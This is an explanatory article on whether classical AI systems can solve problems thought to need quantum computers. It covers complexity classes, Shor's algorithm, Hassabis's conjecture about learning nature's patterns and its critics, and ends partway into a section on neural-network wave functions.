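# Can AI solve problems thought to need quantum computers? How expert predictions of limits have fared

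## What does it mean to say that a problem needs a quantum computer?

A quantum computer is a machine that computes with quantum states of matter or light instead of ordinary bits. Physicists proposed such machines in the early 1980s, partly because ordinary computers were bad at simulating quantum physics. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer would break most of the encryption protecting internet traffic. Researchers have since identified other problems that they expect quantum computers, but not ordinary ones, to solve. Prominent examples of such problems are factoring very large numbers and predicting the behaviour of certain molecules and materials.

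Today's AI systems run on ordinary computers, which physicists call classical, and some leading AI researchers expect them to solve many of the problems on that list without quantum hardware. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has stated this idea most broadly, conjecturing that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model any pattern generated or found in nature. Many quantum computing researchers disagree, partly over physics and mathematics and partly because people use the word "needs" to mean at least three different things.

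### Qubits and interference

A bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for reading 0 and one for reading 1. Squaring an amplitude's size gives the probability of that reading, so a qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 reads as 0 in 36% of cases and as 1 in 64%. A qubit is in superposition when both its amplitudes are nonzero. Several qubits can also be entangled, which means that describing each one separately doesn't capture their combined state. A full description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, which for 300 qubits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

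If a quantum computer holds an equal superposition of all possible answers, reading its output gives one of them at random, which is no better than guessing without the machine. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, explains this in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* He has objected for years to the claim, often made in popular accounts, that a quantum computer tries all possible answers at the same time. A theorem called Holevo's bound limits how much information can be read out: n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes but yield only about n readable bits.

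Quantum algorithms get their speed from interference. Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, so they can cancel. For example, one operation turns a qubit that reads 0 into an even mix of 0 and 1. Applying it again returns the qubit to 0 with certainty, whereas flipping a coin a second time leaves the result just as random. The qubit returns to 0 because the two routes to 1 have amplitudes of +½ and −½, which add up to 0, while the two routes to 0 have amplitudes of +½ each, which add up to 1. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to arrange this on a large scale, so that the routes to wrong answers cancel and the routes to the right one reinforce each other, without knowing the right answer beforehand.

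Shor found such an arrangement for factoring. His algorithm turns the problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, pick a smaller number that shares no factor with it, say 7, and write down the remainders that the powers of 7 leave on division by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start over, so the pattern has a period of 4. Halve the period and take that power of 7, which is 49. Its neighbours 48 and 50 share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, and the job is done. (Some starting numbers give nothing useful, in which case one picks another.)

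A classical computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which for a 600-digit number can be hundreds of digits long. The quantum computer is needed only for that step. It puts its qubits into a superposition of an enormous number of exponents, computes the remainders, and applies the quantum Fourier transform. This makes the contributions that fit the period reinforce each other, while the rest mostly cancel. A classical computer then works out the period from the measured result.

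Shor's algorithm depends on a hidden pattern in its data, and random data almost never contain one. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, concerns random data. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove it, and Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, verified the proof. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) explains that on such data the quantum advantage, measured by how often a machine has to consult its data, is never exponential. The result leaves other kinds of quantum speed-up open, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. It also does not apply to factoring, where the remainders are not random.

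Nobody can yet use Shor's algorithm to break the keys that protect real traffic. Stray interactions with the surroundings ruin qubits, and the only known remedy, quantum error correction, encodes each qubit in dozens or thousands of physical ones. The largest machines have a few thousand error-prone qubits, according to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026). Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard key would take just under a million such qubits.

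### How running time grows

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows as the input gets longer. They usually call it efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. A method whose number of steps grows exponentially, such as 2ⁿ, does not meet this standard. The last column of the table assumes a computer that does a billion steps per second.

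| Input size n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | 27,000 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The same computer finishes the n³ method for an input of size 100 in a thousandth of a second. The dividing line between polynomial and exponential is crude. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is useless, and some methods, including the best published classical ones for factoring, have running times that grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than 2ⁿ. In his column in Quanta Magazine, Aaronson warns anyone who asks how many times faster a quantum computer is that the answer depends on n. For small inputs the quantum computer is slower and more expensive, and its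 advantage appears only as n grows.

Four classes of yes-or-no problems come up constantly:

- P: problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP: problems for which a classical computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one.
- BPP: problems that a classical computer using random numbers can solve in polynomial time, with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input.
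- BQP: problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time, with the same limit on error.

Repeating the run and taking a majority vote soon makes the one-in-three chance of error negligible. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) illustrates NP with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than going through all the candidates. Most experts think a quantum computer would not solve such problems efficiently either. Factoring, in its yes-or-no form, belongs to both NP and BQP, and nobody has shown it to be as hard as the friends problem.

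Everything in P is also in BPP, and everything in BPP is also in BQP. Nobody has proved that BQP is larger than BPP, meaning that it contains even one problem that classical computers cannot solve efficiently. A classical computer can simulate a quantum computer by brute force, taking exponential time but only a modest amount of memory. A proof that BQP is larger than BPP would therefore also prove that some problems solvable with modest memory have no polynomial-time solution, which mathematicians have failed to prove for half a century. AI has not proved it either. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of solutions to open problems in mathematics and computer science at once, and Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, noticed that P ≠ NP and P = BPP were both missing, "surely not for lack of trying".

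The question made the financial news on 4 December 2026, when the investor Martin Shkreli wrote on X that OpenAI had a proof of P = BQP, which would mean that classical computers can efficiently solve every problem in BQP. Financial Watch's *Bitcoin Falls as OpenAI Researchers Deny Viral Cryptography Claim* (2026) reported that he gave no evidence and that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied the claim. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers could in theory forge the signatures that protect bitcoin, but doing so might still be impractical, because a polynomial-time method can be far too slow to use.

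### Three meanings of "needs"

In some cases mathematicians have proved that no classical method can match a quantum one. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The vast world of quantum advantage*, treat such proofs as the gold standard, and their model example is a kind of game. In the best-known version, two players far apart each receive a random bit and answer with a bit. They win if their answers match, except when both received a 1, in which case the answers must differ. Players who rely only on a plan agreed in advance win at most 75% of the time, while those who share entangled particles can win about 85%. Similar proofs exist for communication. One task is to decide which of two sets of directions a vector with 2ⁿ entries belongs to. The sender needs only about n qubits, whereas classical messages would take exponentially many bits.

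No AI can get around these theorems, because they cover every classical strategy, including ones that nobody has thought of. But they concern only players who cannot communicate, messages between two parties, or measurements on quantum objects. None of them is about a computation on data that a single classical machine already holds.

In computation, "needs a quantum computer" nearly always means that nobody has found an efficient classical method for a problem, and experts therefore believe none exists. Computer scientists call such an unproved belief a hardness assumption. Factoring is the standard example. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, Spiropulu and Neven (2026) base their case on "about fifty years of failure" to find a fast classical algorithm, and infer that AI without a quantum computer will not find one either. (Neven works on quantum computing at Google.) The failure is some evidence,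 because anyone who found a method could have read much of the world's encrypted traffic. But it also reflects who searched and what tools they had. Around 2024, Gasarch wrote a note on other hardness assumptions in which he called long failure worth noting but not mathematical evidence. By the time he published it in November 2026, on the blog he shares with Fortnow, AI had overturned three of the assumptions it discussed.

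Some apparent proofs of quantum superiority rest on an assumption of this type. Huang and colleagues describe a result about cooling, in which a quantum computer can efficiently find a state that a cold physical system would settle into, meaning one whose energy no small change can lower. No classical computer can do this efficiently, provided that BQP is larger than BPP. The argument is rigorous, but that assumption is unproved, and if it were false, this result and many others would no longer hold.

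In the weakest sense, a problem needs a quantum computer if today's classical methods require too much computation to solve it. Chemists cannot work out the electronic structure of FeMoco, the cluster of metal atoms where a bacterial enzyme turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Physicists do not know whether the two-dimensional Fermi–Hubbard model, a simplified picture of electrons hopping on a grid, becomes superconducting. Both are strongly correlated systems, whose electrons affect one another too much to be treated separately. Current supercomputers and programs cannot solve these problems, but better programs might.

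Most experimental claims of quantum advantage are also partly of this kind, because the experimenters compare their machine with the best classical method they know. Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does a task that no classical computer can do in comparable time or at comparable cost. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) answers yes, but grants that doubts remain about whether the experiments scale up and how anyone can verify their output. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (2025) describes the recent demonstrations as progress but says they do not yet solve practical problems.

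### Families and single instances

P, BQP and the other classes sort whole families of problems, such as factoring numbers of every length or computing the energy of molecules of every size. They don't apply to a single case. However hard it is to factor one particular 600-digit number, a very short program exists that prints its two factors immediately, but nobody knows which program it is.

This matters for physics and chemistry, where researchers often want to solve a single case, such as the molecule FeMoco. The Fermi–Hubbard model has only a handful of adjustable quantities, and *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, an essay on the blog Quantum Frontiers, observes that the properties of such systems tend to change smoothly as those quantities change. A program that has seen enough solved examples can then predict the properties at other values. So BQP could be larger than BPP, as nearly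 everyone believes, and AI could still solve FeMoco.

A family of problems that is hard as a whole also has easy members. For example, anyone can find a factor of an even number. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work perfectly well on the problems people care about. Encryption needs more than a hard family, because nearly all randomly generated keys must be hard to crack. Similarly, a computer that cracks one key or models one molecule hasn't shown that the whole family is easy.

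### How AI on classical machines could get there

One route is learned approximation, in which a model trained on examples predicts an answer without carrying out the full calculation. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins this way, after training on structures that biologists took fifty years to collect. In theory, a classical computer that receives sample data along with the problem can solve everything in BPP and, complexity theorists expect, some problems outside it. But Spiropulu and Neven argue that the best source of data on strongly correlated electrons will be a quantum computer. Approximation is also more useful in chemistry, where an energy can be very slightly off, than in factoring, where every digit must be correct.

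AI can also find a new algorithm or a new proof. Once an algorithm is written down, it runs on any computer without AI and covers the whole family. A non-quantum example from October 2026 is the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Computer scientists had believed for decades that no method could do substantially better than n² steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Williams published one that takes about n^1.9992, and Aaronson reports that the crucial idea came from an Anthropic model. For a list of a million numbers, the saving is about 1%, ignoring constant factors. That is too small to matter in practice, but it completely refutes the hardness assumption. A fast classical algorithm for factoring would arrive by the same route, as would a proof that none exists, so this kind of AI work can confirm a limit as well as remove one.

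The remaining route is AI engineering of a known method. AI agents take an algorithm published years ago, write faster code for it, adapt it to newer chips and run it on more of them. This doesn't change how quickly the running time grows with the size of the problem. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, a program a thousand times faster raises the largest n it can handle by only ten, for instance from 50 to 60. Engineering therefore cannot make a hard family of problems easy, but it can solve a particular case that was out of reach only because it took too much computing time. It may be enough for a case just beyond the old record.

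People also often credit AI with classical methods that people designed. Researchers in quantum computing were finding such methods well before AI could do research. In 2016 two computer scientists published a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that looked exponentially faster than anything classical. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, found a classical algorithm with comparable performance. A simple example shows the underlying idea. Suppose one has two very long lists of numbers, x and y, scaled so that the squares in each add up to 1, and wants the sum of all the products xᵢyᵢ. Going through the lists would take far too long. Instead, one can pick a position i with probability xᵢ², write down yᵢ/xᵢ, and repeat. The average approaches Σ xᵢ² × (yᵢ/xᵢ) = Σ xᵢyᵢ, and the number of picks needed depends on the accuracy wanted, not on the length of the lists. The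 method assumes a quick way of picking positions with those probabilities. The quantum algorithm made a similar assumption about loading its data, and much of its apparent speedup came from that assumption.

Huang and colleagues call a case like this a pseudo-advantage. It is good evidence that claims of a quantum advantage can be fragile, but it is not evidence about AI. By 2026 it is harder to tell which results are evidence about AI, because people and models work on the same proofs. The sensible test is whether a person or a model supplied the decisive idea. For 3SUM it was the model, even though two people wrote the paper.

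### Scoring a forecast

Some predictions about what AI and classical computers will achieve are probability forecasts, which attach a number between 0 and 1 to a statement that will turn out true or false. For example, a forecaster might assign 0.2 to the statement that somebody will publicly factor a certain 2,048-bit number by the end of 2030. Rules fixed in advance determine what counts as true and who decides. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25 every time. A single score is weak evidence of accuracy, since events given a 20% chance should still happen one time in five,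 so evaluators average scores over many questions. They cannot do this for a flat statement that no classical computer will ever perform some task, because it has no probability attached and usually no date.

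## Can ordinary computers learn to model anything found in nature?

Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture that December, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, he drew a broader conclusion from that work, arguing that classical machines "can do much more than we previously thought" (Hassabis, 2024). He then conjectured that classical learning algorithms can model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". If he is right, quantum computers would not be needed to simulate nature, which was the use physicists first had in mind for them.

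He had made a similar argument at a Google DeepMind event shortly before. According to *Can AI "Beat" Quantum Computing?* (2024), a post on a quantum computing researcher's blog, rdv live from Tokyo, he thought all the important real-world problems have enough structure for classical computers to solve them if somebody has computed a good model in advance.

Hassabis's claim became more cautious over the following year or so. In March 2025 he called himself "Turing's champion", after Alan Turing, whose mathematical model of a computer covers every classical machine. But he introduced the conjecture only as "one potential idea" (University of Cambridge, *Driving scientific discovery with AI*). That July he told Lex Fridman that Nobel lecturers are supposed to be a little provocative, and said that most of the things in nature that interest people have structure that can be learned (Lex Fridman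 Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). In a conversation published in *Dædalus* in 2026, he suggested that classical systems could "maybe in the limit" simulate or learn most natural systems (Hassabis and Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). The change from "any" to "most" matters because a single counterexample would refute the original claim, but it's hard to say what would refute the later one.

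### Computing in advance

Hassabis's two main examples involve choosing among far more possibilities than a computer could check. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and an average protein could in principle fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. A computer checking a billion billion shapes every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵.

His way around this starts with a very large amount of computation done in advance. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played against itself and learned from its mistakes, while AlphaFold trained on protein structures that biologists had already worked out. Training compresses what the examples have in common into a neural network, which can then be reused with little computation. Given a new position or protein, the network picks out the plausible possibilities, and the program searches only among those, guided by a score such as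 the chance of winning.

If a player has 200 legal moves at every turn, looking six moves ahead means considering 200⁶ sequences, or 64 trillion. If a network narrows each turn to the five most promising moves, only 5⁶ sequences remain, or 15,625. The number still grows exponentially with each further move, but AlphaGo also has a learned estimate of who is winning, so it doesn't have to play every sequence out to the end.

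AlphaFold 2, the version that won the prize, fits this description less well. Its network predicts a structure directly from a protein's chemical sequence, then refines it by processing the result again, rather than trying out candidate shapes one after another.

In the *Dædalus* conversation, Hassabis says he looks for three things in a problem before trying this approach: a huge space of combinations, a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, and either plenty of data or a simulator that can generate some. His opponents have focused their criticism on the last requirement.

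He also says that after enough advance computation, the remaining search takes polynomial time. His examples can't establish this, because polynomial time describes how the work grows as problems get larger. AlphaGo plays on a board of one size, and AlphaFold handles proteins of many lengths, but only within the range that living things produce. Both programs show that a classical computer can get good answers at the sizes people care about, which is valuable but doesn't show how the work grows. The computation used in training also matters, because the conjecture says that the algorithm can discover the pattern efficiently as well as model it. If that computation grew exponentially with the size of the system, the method would not meet the conjecture's standard.

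Hassabis told Fridman that he and a few colleagues were working on whether there should be a new class for problems that neural networks can solve in this way. Without a definition of that class, nobody can prove or refute the conjecture mathematically.

### Structure and selection

Hassabis argues that nature has patterns a network can learn because of selection, or what he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shaped proteins, weathering shaped mountains, and the orbits of the planets are the ones that lasted. He says things that survive such a long process are not random, so a network can learn what they have in common and use it to predict new cases. He also points to DeepMind's video generator Veo, which learned to show liquids flowing and light reflecting realistically just from videos. But the videos Veo generates only have to look right, and they show everyday physics that involves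 no quantum effects a classical computer would struggle with.

Large numbers have no such history. Hassabis told Fridman that if the numbers contain no patterns, a network has nothing to learn about factoring them, and "you maybe need a quantum computer". He was also unsure about chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes.

This reasoning is flawed because factoring does have a pattern: the repeating remainders that Shor's algorithm exploits. In response to Hassabis, the blogger at rdv live from Tokyo points out that exponential quantum speed-ups need structure. Neural networks also need structure, so finding it in a natural system doesn't show which kind of machine can exploit it.

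Hassabis often connects his conjecture with whether P equals NP, and a slide in the lecture suggested that classical models of quantum systems could have big implications for that question. In the 2026 conversation he said he suspects that P and NP differ, and that some problems are out of reach in practice without, say, a quantum computer. But whether BQP is larger than BPP, meaning whether quantum computers can efficiently solve problems that classical computers can't, bears more directly on his conjecture. Even if classical computers could efficiently simulate every quantum system, P might still differ from NP, since NP probably contains problems that are hard for quantum computers too.

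In the same conversation, he also doubts whether current quantum theory is complete. He suspects that physicists may eventually find a simpler underlying description that classical computers could handle more easily. That would be a discovery in physics, and AlphaFold's success is not evidence that such a description exists.

### AlphaFold as evidence

In his Cambridge talk, Hassabis used AlphaFold to argue against the need for quantum computers. He said DeepMind's networks had approximated the structures of proteins, even though proteins are quantum systems and "one might think you need quantum simulations" to find their structures. He told Fridman that ten or twenty years earlier, a lot of people would have thought a solution to protein folding was decades away or might require quantum computers.

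He named none of these people on either occasion, and the history in his own lecture suggests that specialists were counting on ordinary computers. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in his Nobel lecture that a protein takes whichever shape minimises its free energy. In 1994 John Moult started CASP, a contest held every two years that compares programs' predictions of protein structures with experimental results. Researchers entered classical programs in it for a quarter of a century before AlphaFold 2 won in 2020. Somebody may well have said that the problem needed quantum simulation, but without a name and a date we can't count that as a failed prediction. AlphaFold did beat expectations about the speed of progress, after a decade in which the best CASP scores had barely improved.

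The 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes also have little to do with quantum physics. They are different arrangements of a chain in space, and are no more quantum than the possible positions in Go. Quantum physics makes a molecule hard to model when its electrons are strongly correlated. Spiropulu and Neven, physicists who argue for quantum computers, themselves discuss proteins whose electrons are not highly entangled. Predicting the shape of such a protein is a very different task from calculating how the electrons in FeMoco behave.

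AlphaFold could avoid quantum calculations because it learned from measured protein structures. Hassabis puts the number of known structures at about 150,000 in the *Dædalus* conversation and about 170,000 in the lecture. Determining one could take years of laboratory work. Each structure is the result of a protein folding according to the laws of physics, and the network learned to predict that result from the protein's sequence without simulating the folding.

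AlphaFold 2's predictions are accurate to about the width of an atom, and within a year DeepMind had used it to predict structures for all 200 million proteins known to science. But it predicts only a protein's folded shape, which Hassabis calls a static snapshot, and doesn't show how the protein folds or how it moves afterwards. AlphaFold 3 added interactions between pairs of molecules, such as a protein and a strand of DNA. Hassabis says that modelling a whole cell will take much more, because its processes involve long chains of interactions among many molecules. Neither version calculates how electrons rearrange in a chemical reaction, which is the kind of problem chemists most want quantum computers for.

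So AlphaFold is good evidence that computers can learn to approximate nature when measurements are plentiful and the answer is a stable shape. It is much weaker evidence about systems for which nobody has the measurements.

### The case for quantum computers

Spiropulu and Neven published their essay in the same issue of *Dædalus* as Hassabis's conversation. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Neven founded Google's Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab in 2012 and still leads it, and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking start-up. Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. He and Neven also both work for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* reported that in August 2026 Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

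Their opening example is factoring. They argue that the training and computation an AI would need grow exponentially with the length of the number, and they estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. They attribute the difficulty to a shortage of training data, which can't be quite right, because anyone can produce unlimited examples by multiplying pairs of primes. But nobody has found a way to get from those examples to a fast general rule.

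An optimization problem might involve finding the best of an astronomical number of possible delivery routes. Finding the very best solution can take too long, and for some problems so can finding a good approximation. Quantum algorithms can often reach a solution of the same quality in quadratically fewer steps, which would cut a trillion steps to a million, and for certain problems in exponentially fewer. But Robbie King, who wrote *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?*, argues in an earlier essay, *Quantum Algorithms: A Call To Action*, that error correction slows quantum computers down too much for a quadratic speed-up to be useful in practice.

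Even if both arguments are correct, they don't refute Hassabis's conjecture. He concedes that factoring may need a quantum computer, and delivery routes are not a pattern found in nature.

Spiropulu and Neven's arguments about physics are a stronger challenge to the idea that ordinary computers can learn to model anything found in nature. They agree that classical methods can sometimes approximate a molecule's static properties in its lowest-energy (ground) state, but they think these methods alone are not enough for dynamics, meaning how a quantum system changes over time. In fusion research, for example, physicists modeling the moments before fuel ignites need to know how strongly a dense plasma slows down a fast alpha particle. The conditions resemble those in Jupiter's core, and an experiment lasts nanoseconds at most. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that collecting one second's worth of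 data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. Without the data, a network has nothing to learn from. Theoretical work indicates that a quantum computer could simulate the process.

Hassabis and his opponents start from nearly the same observation. He reasons that because proteins fold in milliseconds, the physics must follow some efficient route that a classical computer should be able to imitate. Spiropulu and Neven reason that because nature is quantum and produces its systems efficiently, a quantum computer must be able to simulate them efficiently. Their conclusion follows more directly, because an efficient natural process may use quantum effects that a classical computer can't reproduce without exponential work. Hassabis must also assume that this rarely matters for the things people want to predict. AlphaFold supports that assumption for folded proteins, but not for plasmas or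 superconductors.

Scarce data is a problem in biology as well, where few areas have a data bank comparable to the one behind AlphaFold. Spiropulu and Neven point to proteins attached to a membrane or to a ligand, a molecule that binds to a protein, as many drugs do. Magnetic resonance, one of the main ways to measure molecular structure, often fails in these cases, and researchers have to painstakingly adapt the alternatives to each protein.

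AI has nevertheless kept getting better at modelling ligands. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that its IsoDDE system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest combinations of protein and ligand, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. No quantum computer was large enough to have supplied IsoDDE's training data. This improvement suggests that a shortage of data in biology is a weaker barrier than Spiropulu and Neven imply, though it doesn't answer the argument about fusion plasmas, for which there is hardly any data to start from.

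Their last argument applies to every kind of computing. Information must be stored in some physical form, so the laws of physics determine which operations a computer can carry out, and they expect the most advanced AI to eventually use the most powerful operations available. They predict that AI will have merged with quantum computing before the field of AI is a hundred years old, which by their dating means around 2050. Hindustan Times' *AI and quantum computers will be frenemies* recounts an early, failed attempt to combine the two. Google and NASA opened a laboratory in 2013 to speed up machine learning with a quantum computer from the Canadian company D-Wave, but a paper the following year showed that the machine was no better at the job than an ordinary graphics chip.

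### Signals that no classical learner could predict

Suppose somebody wanted to refute Hassabis's conjecture. A problem that is merely hard for classical computers wouldn't be enough, since the conjecture is about patterns and allows the computer to learn from examples. King asks in *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* what would count. Imagine a family of quantum systems of every size N, with a number of adjustable settings that grows polynomially with N, and some measurable property that depends on the settings. King calls the property a signal and sets three conditions:

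- A quantum computer can calculate the signal efficiently. This rules out signals that shrink exponentially as N grows, which would be too faint to detect.
- Somebody can verify the answer, at least with an ideal quantum computer. An example is the average result of a measurement repeated many times, because a second machine running the same experiment should get the same average.
- For randomly chosen settings, the signal is typically hard for a classical computer to calculate. A family with only a few hard cases hidden among easy ones doesn't qualify.

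If a signal meets all three conditions, King argues, a machine-learning model may be unable to predict it with a polynomial amount of classical computing, even after training on examples. The number of settings has to grow because examples can cover a small, fixed number of them. With three settings and ten possible values for each, a thousand examples cover every combination, and a model can fill in the values between them. With a hundred settings there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and any collection of examples covers only a tiny fraction of them, so the model has to discover a rule. The third condition is meant to ensure that no fast classical rule exists.

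The best-known demonstrations of quantum advantage do not meet these conditions. In random circuit sampling, a quantum computer applies a random series of operations to its qubits and reads out a string of bits, over and over. The task does seem hard. Aaronson writes in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that such experiments clearly beat what existing classical computers can easily simulate, unless somebody finds a much better classical algorithm. But with 50 qubits there are about 10¹⁵ possible strings, so two runs that record a million strings each will almost certainly have none in common, even if both machines work perfectly. The lists look featureless, which leaves an AI with no pattern to discover, and in the range where quantum computers are furthest ahead nobody can efficiently check that they are right. John Preskill, a physicist at Caltech, describes the same problem in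 Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025).

King adds that a useful computation is always verifiable in some way. If a computer helps to design a new superconductor and the material superconducts, that result confirms the prediction. Requiring a computation to be verifiable therefore rules out sampling as a counterexample without excluding anything that people would want to use.

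Other candidates fail for less obvious reasons. In the earlier essay, King warns about signals that are almost the same for nearly every choice of settings, because a classical program can match the quantum computer by giving the typical value every time. FeMoco and the Fermi–Hubbard model don't count either, however difficult they are today, because neither is a family with a growing number of settings.

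A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm on randomly chosen keys would probably meet all three conditions. It finds the factors efficiently, anyone can check them by multiplying, and cryptographers believe that random keys are hard for classical computers. The computer is also a physical object, so the conjecture is probably false if "generated in nature" includes machines that people build. Hassabis seems to exclude these, since he told Fridman that his argument may not hold for man-made things. King regards a Google experiment on how information spreads through random circuits as the first demonstration of a suitably complex signal on a quantum device, but that system was also artificial. The question is still open for naturally occurring systems, and nobody has yet shown that one meets all three conditions.

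### Quantum computers as a source of data

Many researchers expect AI and quantum computers to be used together. The quantum computer would calculate accurate examples, and a classical neural network would learn from them and then make predictions without the quantum computer. King thinks this may be the only practical way to get enough accurate training data for strongly correlated systems, because laboratory experiments are too difficult, slow and unreliable. Spiropulu and Neven compare the quantum computer to a programmable laboratory.

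In his December 2025 talk, Preskill asked, "Will AI eat quantum's lunch?" He noted that classical methods in chemistry and materials science have been improving rapidly, largely because of better algorithms. But he said a lack of training data is holding AI back for now on strongly correlated matter, and he expected data from quantum experiments and simulations to help. He thought it was hard to foresee how much practical difference the resulting predictions would make.

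In Hindustan Times, two IBM executives describe a loop in which quantum simulations would supply training examples in chemistry, and the trained model would pick out promising reactions for the quantum computer to simulate next. IBM builds both AI models and quantum computers, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Chad Edwards, however, did not wait for such a loop to start. He was so struck by how fast AI was improving that he left a senior position at the quantum computing company Quantinuum to co-found CuspAI, which uses pattern recognition to tackle some of the same problems.

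If the loop works, both sides will have been partly right, because a quantum computer would be needed to produce the data but an ordinary computer could make every later prediction. A central question is therefore how many examples the model would need, and theorists have proved bounds for some kinds of quantum system. Another question is whether better classical algorithms or faster laboratory work could supply the same data first. There is time for this, because current quantum computers can carry out calculations with thousands of two-qubit operations, while Preskill says a wide range of applications will require billions or trillions.

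AI may help quantum computers arrive sooner. In an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, Hassabis says that DeepMind is helping Google's quantum team with error correction, "and then maybe one day they'll help us". That collaboration produced AlphaQubit, a neural network that identifies which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. It made fewer mistakes than the best method designed by people. Training data is plentiful because researchers can insert errors into simulated circuits and train the network on the results. In April 2026, a group including the Harvard physicist Mikhail Lukin described a newer network for the same task. According to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team receives $12 million in federal funds to advance quantum computing* (2026), it achieved error rates up to 17 times lower than existing versions and ran thousands of times faster.

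## How do neural networks predict quantum systems, and where do they stop?

Spiropulu and Neven's strongest objection to Hassabis's conjecture is that a network has no data to learn from when nobody has measured the system. Physicists can partly get around this by training a network using only the equations of quantum mechanics, without any examples. They have also proved that, for some materials, a network needs surprisingly few examples. Chemists mostly train networks on huge collections of approximate calculations. Researchers use these methods because the exact calculation soon becomes too large for any classical computer.

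### Why fifty spins are too many

Physicists usually test new methods on spins. A spin is a tiny magnet, such as the one every electron carries. Measuring it gives either up or down, so it behaves like a qubit. The full description of n spins, called the wave function, has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each combination of results, such as up-down or down-up for two spins.

A system of 30 spins has about a billion amplitudes, which take up 8.6 gigabytes at 8 bytes each and fit on a good laptop. A system of 50 spins has 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 quadrillion, which take up about 9 petabytes and would fill nine thousand one-terabyte drives. Each additional spin doubles the storage needed, and a speck of real material contains far more than 50 spins.

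Physicists usually want to find the lowest-energy (ground) state first, because it describes how the electrons in many materials behave even at room temperature. The wave functions that occur in nature tend to contain much less information than 2ⁿ unrelated numbers would, so they may be compressible.

### Training without examples

Carleo and Troyer (2016), in *Solving the Quantum Many-Body Problem with Artificial Neural Networks*, did this by using a neural network as the wave function. *Science* published the paper in 2017, and physicists now call such networks neural quantum states. The network doesn't store the amplitudes. It takes one configuration of spins as input and calculates the amplitude for it. If each spin sⱼ is +1 for up or −1 for down, their network is

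ψ(s) = exp(Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ) × Πᵢ 2 cosh(bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼsⱼ)

where a, b and W are adjustable weights, and i runs over a layer of "hidden" units that connect distant spins. For a ring of 80 spins and 320 hidden units, W contains 25,600 numbers, compared with 1.2 × 10²⁴ amplitudes. Every position on the ring is equivalent, so the units can share weights, which reduces W to 320 numbers.

To find good weights without knowing the right answer, Carleo and Troyer used an old result called the variational principle. For any wave function ψ, the average energy

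E = ⟨ψ|H|ψ⟩ / ⟨ψ|ψ⟩

is never lower than the true ground-state energy. (H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the interactions between the spins.) A lower energy therefore always means a better estimate of the ground-state energy, and the program can simply keep adjusting the weights to bring E down.

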